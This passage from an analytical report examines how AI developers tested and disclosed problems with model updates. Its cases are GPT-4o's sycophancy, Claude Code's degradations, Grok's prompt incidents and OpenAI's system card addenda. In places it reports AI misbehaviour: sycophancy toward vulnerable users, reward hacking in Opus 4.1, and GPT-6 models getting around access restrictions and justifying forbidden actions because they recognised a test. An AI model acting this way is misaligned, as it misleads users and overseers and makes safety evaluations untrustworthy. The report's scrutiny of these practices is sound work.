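This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the testers discussed the problem on Slack but did not name it in their formal assessment. The article places the Slack channel before the launch decision but doesn't give an exact date. If the employees remember correctly, "slightly off" was a mild summary of a specific warning, and the people who approved the release had less reason to dismiss that warning as a matter of taste.

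The accounts also conflict on the rollback. OpenAI told users they were back on a version with "more balanced" behavior. According to the Times, this was GG, a version from late March that was itself sycophantic. Altman's own words support this part of the report, since he blamed more than one recent update for making ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding that OpenAI wanted to keep. GG may still have been better than HH, so "more balanced" could be accurate as a comparison. But OpenAI didn't warn in either of its posts that the restored version had a milder form of the same fault. GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

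OpenAI also had signs of trouble before the April review. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails "got it on our radar as something we should be paying attention to".

### What the court filings add

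Lawsuits have so far revealed much less about the April review. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that California has combined many of the private suits over GPT-4o into one proceeding in San Francisco. The cases were still at an early stage in August 2026, when the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

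Some court filings cite OpenAI's first post as an admission. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man with bipolar disorder who came to believe that he was Jesus Christ and attempted suicide. It quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o "skewed" toward "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses. But most of the conversations it describes date from February and March 2025, before the late April update that OpenAI was writing about, so the quotation doesn't show what the company knew about the model Lines was using. Altman's remark about several updates and the Times report on GG are better evidence that the problem predated that update, though they don't establish exactly when it began.

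The complaint also alleges that OpenAI rushed safety testing for GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, including by compressing it into one week. These allegations may be evidence of the company's habits, but they don't show how it tested the April 2025 update.

The Florida Attorney General (2026) disputes OpenAI's account more directly. In a June 2026 complaint, the state describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations", whereas OpenAI had described it as an unintended result of training. Florida cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That is evidence of agreeable behavior, but the same pattern could arise whether or not anyone intended it. A company that makes many versions and releases the one that people like best and return to most can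 end up with a sycophantic model without intending to.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states present sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement.

OpenAI has denied responsibility in an earlier lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. In a November 2025 court filing, it called his death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of his chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it. The chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). This defense concerns the cause of one death and does not explain how OpenAI weighed its testers' warnings against the A/B results.

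The answer could be in OpenAI's internal records. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The subpoena covers records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged, which could include the test results for HH and the messages in the Slack channel.

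## Postmortems of changes to prompts, settings and serving code

OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy mostly on changes made in training. Anthropic and xAI have published accounts of four incidents in which the weights stayed the same and the problem was caused by a default setting, a system prompt or the code around the model. Users can experience these problems as if the model itself had become worse.

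### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, programmers began complaining that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem that traced the complaints to three changes. Each affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

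Anthropic made the earliest of these changes on 4 March, when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long on high that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic knew from internal tests that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and the company reversed its decision on 7 April.

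The tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. It didn't publish the size of the loss, so outsiders can't tell whether users were objecting to a small decline or the tests had underestimated a large one. Anthropic also knew when it made the change that the deployed model would be slightly less capable by default. This fits poorly with its assurance, in the same post, that "we never intentionally degrade our models", although the assurance is true of the weights.

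Anthropic explained the lower default in a message inside the program, and a spokesperson later pointed out that the change was also listed in the changelog. The changelog entry, which NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces, called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" but left out the lower test results.

The date of the reversal is less clear than the postmortem suggests. According to the Claude Code changelog, the 7 April version restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who paid through the API or a cloud provider, but the changelog did not mention individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. In claudekit's unofficial copy of later release notes, the default for these subscribers rises to high only in version 2.1.117, which came after the 20 April release. If the copy is accurate, Max subscribers using Opus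 4.6 had the lower default for more than six weeks, not five.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for earlier edits are available at each later step. Anthropic also caches recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After an hour without activity, the cached copy is gone and the model has to process the whole conversation again. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped code to reduce that cost by deleting old reasoning when someone returned to an idle session.

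The code should have done this once, but it deleted everything except the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If a user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a step, even the reasoning behind that step was deleted. Claude kept working without a record of its reasons, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

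This code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, automated verification, and everyday use by staff. The bug occurred only in sessions left idle for over an hour, which made it easy to miss. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version customers had.

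Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. In the changelog for that version, Anthropic listed more than 40 improvements and fixes, including one to the padding around a login link, but left this fix out. Users whose sessions improved could not have learned why until Anthropic published the postmortem.

Afterwards, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered a single bug that the engineers already knew about, so it doesn't show how many other bugs the newer model would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

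The last change was the prompt line that limited the length of answers. Anthropic added it on 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, a model that tends to write a lot. The line told Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls (steps such as reading a file or running a command) and at most 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. The line had passed weeks of testing. Engineers found the 3 percent drop in an evaluation run as part of an ablation, in which they removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. Both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did worse with the line, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

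Engineers found only this last fault through an evaluation, which they ran because of complaints that had started weeks before the line was added to the prompt. Without the two earlier problems, the line might have stayed there much longer.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also promised a waiting period and gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less intelligent, and said more staff would use the exact version that customers have. These measures address the faults well, but more testing would not have prevented the decision of 4 March.

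Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, called the postmortem constructive but told LeadDev that it appeared about seven weeks after the first change. For much of that time, users had to work out for themselves whether Claude Code had changed or they were imagining it.

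### Why a 3 percent drop is hard to see

Suppose a prompt edit lowers the share of evaluation tasks that Claude Code completes from 70 percent to 67 percent, and an engineer tests each version on a different set of 500 tasks. Two equally good versions could easily differ by 5 points in this test because one got easier tasks or better luck, so a 3-point gap is only weak evidence that the edit made Claude Code worse.

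The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Engineers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, in which two identical versions look different. At that level, a test with 500 tasks per version has a power of about 17 percent for detecting the drop from 70 to 67 percent, so it would miss the drop about five times out of six.

A common target is 80 percent power. The number of tasks each version then needs is roughly

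n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to the 80 percent power. With rates of 0.70 and 0.67, the formula gives about 3,750 tasks per version. Because the difference is squared, a drop half as large needs about four times as many tasks.

Engineers can do much better by running both versions on the same tasks, so that neither gets an easier set. The comparison then depends only on the tasks where the outcomes differ. If they differ on a tenth of the tasks, about 870 tasks are enough for 80 percent power. The outcomes would differ on about 87 tasks, and the old version would do better on about 57 of them and the new one on about 30.

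Even so, running 870 realistic coding tasks can be expensive, since a model may take many steps on each. A company that wants to test every line of a prompt on every model has to repeat the comparison many times.

Anthropic didn't disclose how many tasks its evaluations contained, whether both versions ran on the same tasks, or whether the 3 percent drop it reported was relative or in percentage points. A relative drop of 3 percent would lower a 70 percent success rate to 67.9 percent. Detecting that drop would require about 7,600 tasks per version if each version ran on different tasks.

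This uncertainty affects both of Anthropic's findings about the prompt line. Weeks of testing may have found "no regressions" because the tests covered the wrong kind of task or were too small to detect a loss of this size. The later drop could be partly chance, because it appeared in one evaluation out of a broader set, and an engineer who checks 20 evaluations at the 5 percent level should expect about one false alarm. Both models got worse, which makes chance less likely, though two unrelated tests would be stronger evidence. Removing the line was still sensible, since the downside was little more than some longer answers.

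### An audit of one programmer's sessions

Users had produced a detailed analysis three weeks before the postmortem. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, wrote on GitHub that Claude could not "be trusted to perform complex engineering", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits Ben Vanik with the data analysis behind the complaint. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text from logs of Vanik's work, and Vanik posted it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026).

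The logs cover 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls. Claude read 6.6 files per edit until 12 February, but only 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files that it had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 percent. Vanik had to interrupt it 0.9 times per thousand tool calls at the start, 5.9 times in March and 11.4 times in the final days.

Anthropic began hiding the text of Claude's reasoning in early March, so to find out whether Claude was reasoning less, Vanik estimated the length of each block of reasoning from the coded signature attached to it. In 7,146 blocks where the text was still visible, signature length and reasoning length had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month and about 600 in March. This assumes that the relationship between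 signatures and reasoning stayed the same after Anthropic hid the text, which Vanik could not check.

Anthropic's postmortem supports some of the audit's claims but not others:

| Claim in the audit | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse in March | Supported. The lower default effort began on 4 March. |
| Claude reasoned less | Supported for March, since lower effort means less reasoning. |
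| It got worse again in late March | Consistent with the bug of 26 March, though the audit did not identify that bug. |
| The decline began in mid-February | Not supported. The earliest change Anthropic listed was on 4 March. |
| The decline coincided with the hiding of reasoning | Anthropic did not list this as a cause. |
| Anthropic rations reasoning according to load | Not supported. None of the three changes worked this way. |

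Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change", which affected what users saw and not how much the model thought. The audit's figures support him, since reasoning had already shrunk by about two-thirds in February, before Anthropic hid any of it. Vanik's complaint that users could no longer check for themselves is still fair.

The cause of the February decline is less clear. Zhang reports in *Claude Code's Feb–Mar 2026 Updates Quietly Broke Complex Engineering* that Anthropic introduced Opus 4.6 that month and, on 9 February, "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn. Adaptive thinking could explain the shorter reasoning, but shorter reasoning isn't necessarily a fault, since a model may need less of it on easy steps. The timing alone doesn't show that the change made the work worse. Anthropic's postmortem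 doesn't discuss adaptive thinking.

The audit's starting point also looks unreliable. The earliest logs date from January, before Opus 4.6 came out, so they record an older model. The percentages imply only about 1,160 edits in the good period, compared with about 14,900 in the bad one. Within the supposedly good period, the number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the first week of February. The user was satisfied during that drop, so the measure probably depends heavily on the kind of work.

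Vanik's work went from one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler project in February to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects in early March. Running more sessions at once on less familiar code could have produced more errors even if the model had not changed.

In the audit, a small program that stopped Claude from ending its work too early intervened 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik built the program in response to this behavior, and if it wasn't running before 8 March, the zero doesn't show that the behavior was absent then. The total is also doubtful, since the table of categories adds up to 149 cases and the daily counts add up to 176.

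Anthropic had better data than Vanik, but for weeks it could not reproduce the problem in its own use or evaluations. It said users had made the fixes possible by posting specific, reproducible examples. The audit was right that something was wrong, and it came three weeks before Anthropic's explanation, but it was a poor guide to the causes.

### Faults that evaluations missed in 2025

Anthropic had a similar incident seven months earlier, in August 2025, when the routing bug that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers overlapped with two bugs in the code that picks each word. One of these two occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could exclude the most likely word. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

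In its September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic admitted that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". The routing bug, which at first affected 0.8 percent of answers, shows how hard such faults can be to detect. If the bug ruined every answer it affected, and the model normally succeeded on 70 percent of test tasks, the success rate would fall by about 0.56 percentage points. An evaluation that used different tasks for each version would need about 105,000 tasks per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop.

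Claude often recovered from errors the bugs caused, so they did not ruin every answer. If Claude writes a faulty line of code and then repairs it, a test that checks only the finished program will record a success, even though the user has waited longer and seen a mistake Claude would not normally make. A test that also counted errors along the way would be more sensitive to this kind of fault.

Engineers could have learned a lot from the conversations that had gone wrong, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when they may read them, particularly if the user has not submitted them as feedback. Most users would presumably want these rules, though they make faults harder to investigate. Anthropic therefore asked people to report bad responses and promised tools for investigating those reports without weakening privacy. This helps with faults people notice, but much less with wrong answers that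 look right, because people don't report them.

Anthropic received many complaints but had no good way to connect them to particular changes. Each bug caused different symptoms at a different rate on different hardware, so some users had serious problems while others saw none. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately suspect that day's routine change to server traffic. They later concluded, solely from user reports that matched its symptoms, that one of the other bugs had probably affected the older model Claude Opus 3. They could not reproduce that bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the code change there as a precaution.

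Anthropic's public notices during the incident were less reliable than the postmortem. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), posted on 9 September, described two bugs and declared both resolved. The postmortem, published eight days later, described three. It also said that Anthropic had finished rolling out the fix for the routing bug to its own products and Google's cloud only by 16 September, and was still rolling it out to Amazon's. A customer who reran tests after the first notice could therefore have been testing a system that still had the routing bug.

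To prevent a repeat, Anthropic announced evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. In April 2026 it again reported that early complaints had been hard to tell from "normal variation in user feedback", though this time the faults were in Claude Code, not the serving code.

### xAI's two accounts of Grok

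Anthropic's changes passed its review process, but a change at xAI avoided review. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about how often HBO had changed its name.

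In its statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, xAI wrote that the edit had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and that its code review for prompt changes "was circumvented". xAI did not quote the edit, identify the person or explain how someone could get around the review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

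A similar incident had occurred in February 2025, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. The company therefore knew after February that one person could alter what Grok told the public, and this was evidently still possible three months later.

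The July 2025 incident had a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that prepares input for Grok. The update added old instructions that the company no longer meant to use, and Grok began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

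xAI's explanation of this incident was much more detailed. Its engineers ran ablations, as Anthropic would with Claude Code's prompt, and identified three instructions as the main causes. One was the line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The others told Grok to match the tone and context of a post and to reply "just like a human". According to xAI, these made Grok continue in the direction of whatever thread it was answering, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. That explanation is plausible and unusually specific, but xAI published no figures on how often Grok misbehaved with each line present or removed.

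The account's list of causes also leaves out an instruction that closely resembles one of the three xAI blamed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added to its published prompt an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI removed it on 8 July, the day it switched off the bot, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Perhaps the ablations had ruled it out as a cause. If so, publishing that result would have helped, because readers of the public prompt had good reason to suspect the instruction.

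It is also unclear what review the July update went through. xAI described demanding tests for changes to the bot, first of the model alone and then of the whole system, including attempts to provoke bad behavior, but did not say whether anyone ran them on the update of 7 July. The safeguards xAI promised in May dealt with employees who edit the prompt. They may not have covered an engineer who edits other code that adds text to the prompt, although both kinds of edit can change the text Grok receives.

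After the incident, xAI deleted the old instructions, repeated its tests with simulations of the threads that had gone wrong, and promised to publish the bot's new prompt. A week later it also had to change Grok 4's prompts. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 had searched the web and found the viral posts in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Those posts did not exist before July, so earlier tests could not have included them. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about the model's identity, and Willison (2025) linked to the published edit.

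That month, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), US lawmakers asked xAI which checks it had actually introduced after May and whether it had departed from its usual process when it updated Grok on 14 May. xAI had written in its July statement that it had added new monitoring and "pre-release processes", but had not described them.

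## System card addenda for updated models

Unlike a postmortem, an addendum to a system card usually covers a change that went as planned. It lists test scores for the new version next to those for an old one, which release notes almost never do. It is much shorter than a full card because the developer repeats only some of the tests and refers readers to the older document for the rest.

### The October 2025 update to GPT-5

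When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it said in the system card that it was still working on better tests for conversations about mental and emotional distress. On 3 October, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant. On 27 October it published an addendum with scores for the 15 August and 3 October versions.

The main metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of answers that a language model judges to be allowed under OpenAI's policies. A high score does not necessarily mean that the answers were good. The table shows six of the 13 categories. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's scores.

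| Category | 15 August | 3 October | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% | down 90% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% | down 95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | down 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | down 44% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% | down 15% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% | up 12% |

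The October version did better in every category except extremism. It was also slightly harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving answers it should refuse.

OpenAI writes in the introduction that the update reduced responses that "fall short of our desired behavior" by 65 to 80 percent. None of the tests in the addendum shows a reduction in that range, so the figure seems to come from a separate measurement, which OpenAI doesn't define there. "Desired behavior" is probably a stricter standard than "not_unsafe", since an answer can break no rule and still miss a sign of distress. Readers also can't tell from the addendum whether OpenAI measured the reduction in real conversations or in difficult test cases.

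The two largest gains should also be read with some caution, because building a test from cases that existing models handle badly puts the old version at a disadvantage. If an old and a new version each fail in 10 of 1,000 conversations, but in different ones, they are equally safe. Yet the old version would score close to zero on a test built from its own ten failures, and the new one would score close to 100 percent. The real difference in October was probably large, but the rise from 27.3 to 92.6 percent may well exaggerate it.

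In the addendum, OpenAI also reports, without comment, a decline on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. Correct answers fell from 46 to 44 percent, and the hallucination rate rose from 49 to 52 percent. That is roughly 120 more false answers, probably too many to be chance. The decline may have come from the training that made the model safer for people in distress, or from something else in the update. Users had the less accurate version for 24 days before OpenAI published the figures.

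### The missing report on the August version

The 15 August version replaced the launch model after eight days. For that version, OpenAI's announcement of the addendum links to the ChatGPT release notes, not a safety report. ConductAtlas's copy of OpenAI's list of system cards contains no report on it either. Its safety scores therefore seem to have first appeared on 27 October, after OpenAI had replaced it.

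This gap makes the October figures harder to interpret, because the addendum has no column for the model that OpenAI launched on 7 August. The August version's score of 50.7 percent on emotional reliance could reflect a weakness that GPT-5 had from the start, or one that the 15 August update introduced. If the update introduced it, part of the October improvement only fixed what the update had made worse. OpenAI could have settled this by running the new tests on the launch model.

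### What an addendum leaves to the older card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers most safeguards in one sentence, describing them as "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 card. A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 documents. A reader who wants to know what protected users of GPT-5.2 has to read the original card, look for changes in the GPT-5.1 addendum, and guess what "largely" leaves out. The reader also has to notice any corrections OpenAI has since made to the original card.

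Referring to an older card makes sense for protections outside the model. A filter that scans answers for weapons instructions can work much the same way after the developer replaces the model. It is riskier to assume that the model's own behavior has stayed the same, because retraining can change it unexpectedly, as it did with GPT-4o.

Anthropic made that assumption for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, but checked it. The *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that Anthropic built the model in a way that should keep its character close to that of Claude Opus 4, so it ran only a "lightweight" assessment to detect large, unexpected shifts. An automated auditor based on Opus 4 held 1,160 simulated conversations with each of three models, mostly about extreme situations such as a request for help acquiring nuclear weapons. Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25 percent less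 often than Opus 4 and otherwise behaved very similarly.

Anthropic also shortened its tests of single requests that violate its usage policy and ran them only in English. Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 percent (±0.29 points) of these requests, compared with 97.27 percent (±0.43 points) for Opus 4. Failures fell by more than half, and given the margins of error, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's October 2025 addendum has no margins of error, so readers cannot tell which of its smaller differences are meaningful.

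Some results in both companies' addenda come from models that were close but not identical to the released version. Anthropic tested versions still in training to see whether they would resort to blackmail in a simulated scenario. OpenAI relied on "near-final checkpoints", snapshots saved shortly before the end of training, when it judged that GPT-5.1 had no plausible chance of reaching the "High" risk level in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The last bit of training probably changes such abilities very little, but it could matter more for tone and tact, which a developer may still be adjusting just before release.

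A developer can also use one model's results as evidence about another model released at the same time. OpenAI treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same underlying model but does more computation in parallel for each answer. OpenAI tests Pro separately only where it thinks the extra computation could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

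### Regressions in models that went out anyway

Addenda are useful partly because developers sometimes use them to report that a new model is worse. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.1 Thinking had regressed on self-harm prompts that include images. The model also did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. GPT-5.1 Instant scored higher than the August version of GPT-5 Instant in every category of forbidden content. But it did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance, so OpenAI lost a little of the October improvement within six weeks.

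OpenAI released both models and promised further work. By then it had added mental health and emotional reliance tests to its safety review before each release, so a lower score on one of them evidently doesn't block a launch by itself. OpenAI may have a minimum score below which it wouldn't launch, but it didn't publish one. It also didn't explain why it found the regression on self-harm images acceptable. Perhaps the regression was tiny, or other safeguards covered the risk.

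For GPT-5.1, OpenAI also reported early results from its A/B tests. These suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant was slightly better than the October version on mental health, although it had done slightly worse in offline evaluations, and possibly worse on emotional reliance. OpenAI had low confidence in both findings because bad responses are rare and the tests were fairly small. If a model responds badly in 1 of 10,000 chats, a test with 100,000 chats will produce about 10 bad responses. If a new version produced 15, it might be 50 percent worse, or the difference might be chance. OpenAI said it would continue the measurements after launch. It has far more conversations to measure then, but any regression already affects all users.

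Anthropic reported a regression in Opus 4.1 involving reward hacking, which means using a loophole to satisfy the letter of a task. A model might write code that prints the answer a test expects without solving the problem. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.1 hacked as often as Opus 4 on average but did slightly worse on some of them. Anthropic concluded that the new model "may be somewhat more likely to hack in deployment settings". Customers can learn from this warning what to watch for in their own work, which they often can't learn from a table of scores.

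A larger decline appeared in October 2026, when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-6 Luna for ChatGPT's free users. According to *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, OpenAI tested whether the model encourages teenagers to depend on it emotionally and included the results in its safety report. The old model scored 92.7 percent and the new one 73.4 percent, so the new model failed more than three times as often on these difficult cases. Scores for self-harm, gore and sexual content also fell. OpenAI kept the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6.

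According to the same report, when an access restriction blocked the task, GPT-6 Sol got around the restriction in 28 percent of cases and GPT-6 Luna in 15.9 percent, both less often than the GPT-5.6 models. But the models increasingly recognized that they were being evaluated, and often justified a forbidden action by reasoning that the environment was artificial. OpenAI acknowledged that this makes it uncertain how well the results reflect real behavior, 华尔街见闻 reports.

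### What "comparable" can hide

OpenAI's report on the August 2026 update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), calls two models comparable when the difference between their scores isn't statistically significant. This is less reassuring when there are fewer test prompts, and OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts for these tests.

Some of the sets appear to be small. In the extremism row, all six models' scores match whole numbers of acceptable answers out of 53. If there were 53 prompts, the fall from 94.3 percent for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol would be a difference of two answers. That could easily be chance, but a test this small would also miss a real decline of that size most of the time.

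The new tests for users under 18 have the same weakness. On questions about eating disorders, the score rose from 63.5 percent for the June version to 80.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. Under an ordinary significance test, that result would imply that the test set had roughly 50 prompts or fewer. OpenAI could therefore also have described a fall of 17 points as "broadly comparable".

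### Which updates get a report

In its account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it publishes safety test results in system cards for its "big new launches". It didn't define "big", and its page of safety reports has no rule for deciding which updates qualify. Limiting system cards to big launches helps explain why OpenAI published no scores for the April update, which it had considered fairly subtle.

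When Anthropic released Opus 4.1, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, required a full set of evaluations for any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one to have undergone them. A model met this standard if it had at least four times the effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) on tests related to the risks, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic tested it voluntarily to track its progress and check its assumptions about safety.

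This rule usefully compares a new model with the last fully assessed model, not just with the previous version. If a developer released three updates after a full assessment, each increasing effective compute 1.7 times, no single update would reach the threshold. But the third model would have almost five times the effective compute of the assessed model, so it would require full tests. A developer that compared each update only with the one before could miss this gradual change.

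However, the rule would not have caught a fault like the sycophancy in GPT-4o, because a model can flatter its users more without becoming more capable. The rule also specified when Anthropic had to run tests but not when the company had to publish an addendum.

OpenAI's practice is harder to reduce to a rule. It reported on the October 2025 update, which was meant to improve safety, and on models that became the new default for many users. But the list copied by ConductAtlas contains no report on the new system prompt that OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026. Anthropic's comparisons of Claude with and without its standard prompt show that a new prompt can change behavior considerably, so the lack of retraining isn't a good reason to leave such a change out.

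Readers can't tell from the form of a report how large the change was. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a specialized model for the life sciences. But GPT-6.2 has a full card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), with its own revision log.

OpenAI published three reports on GPT-6 Luna in under six weeks, and a customer who wanted to follow the model's safety results had to find all of them. The first was an appendix added on 22 September 2026 to the card for a different model, GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on 7 October, and an addendum dated 29 October covered an update.

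At least the reports now tend to appear sooner. The release dates for the October 2026 models below come from OpenAI announcements.

| Model or version | Release | Safety scores published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 15 Aug 2025 | 27 Oct 2025 | 73 days |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 3 Oct 2025 | 27 Oct 2025 | 24 days |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 12 Nov 2025 | None |
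| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August versions | 6 Aug 2026 | 6 Aug 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October versions | 7 Oct 2026 | 7 Oct 2026 | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 Oct 2026 | 26 Oct 2026 | None |

If a developer publishes its report on release day, companies that build on the model can review the regressions before they switch. Publishing later can be worthwhile if the developer uses the time to collect evidence from real use, but OpenAI's October 2025 addendum reports only offline tests, apart from the unexplained figure of 65 to 80 percent.

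### When the comparison model keeps changing

Even a prompt and detailed report can mislead if the older model in the comparison has changed since its own launch. As OpenAI warns, its scores for older models come from their latest versions. The August 2026 report shows how far these can be from the launch scores, because it has separate columns for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
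|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

If two system cards each tested the latest version at the time but listed it only as "GPT-5.5 Instant", one from before the May update would show 83.6 percent for sexual content and one from July would show 97.0 percent, with nothing in the name to explain the difference. A customer who still relied on the earlier figure in July would, in this case, have thought the model performed much worse than it did.

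Whether GPT-5.6 Sol looks like an improvement also depends on which version of GPT-5.5 Instant it is compared with. In all three rows, it did better than the first version and worse than the June update. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, its failure rate was 9.9 percent, compared with 16.1 percent for the first version and 3.3 percent for the June update. For these safety tests, OpenAI's main comparison was with the June update, which GPT-5.6 Sol replaced.

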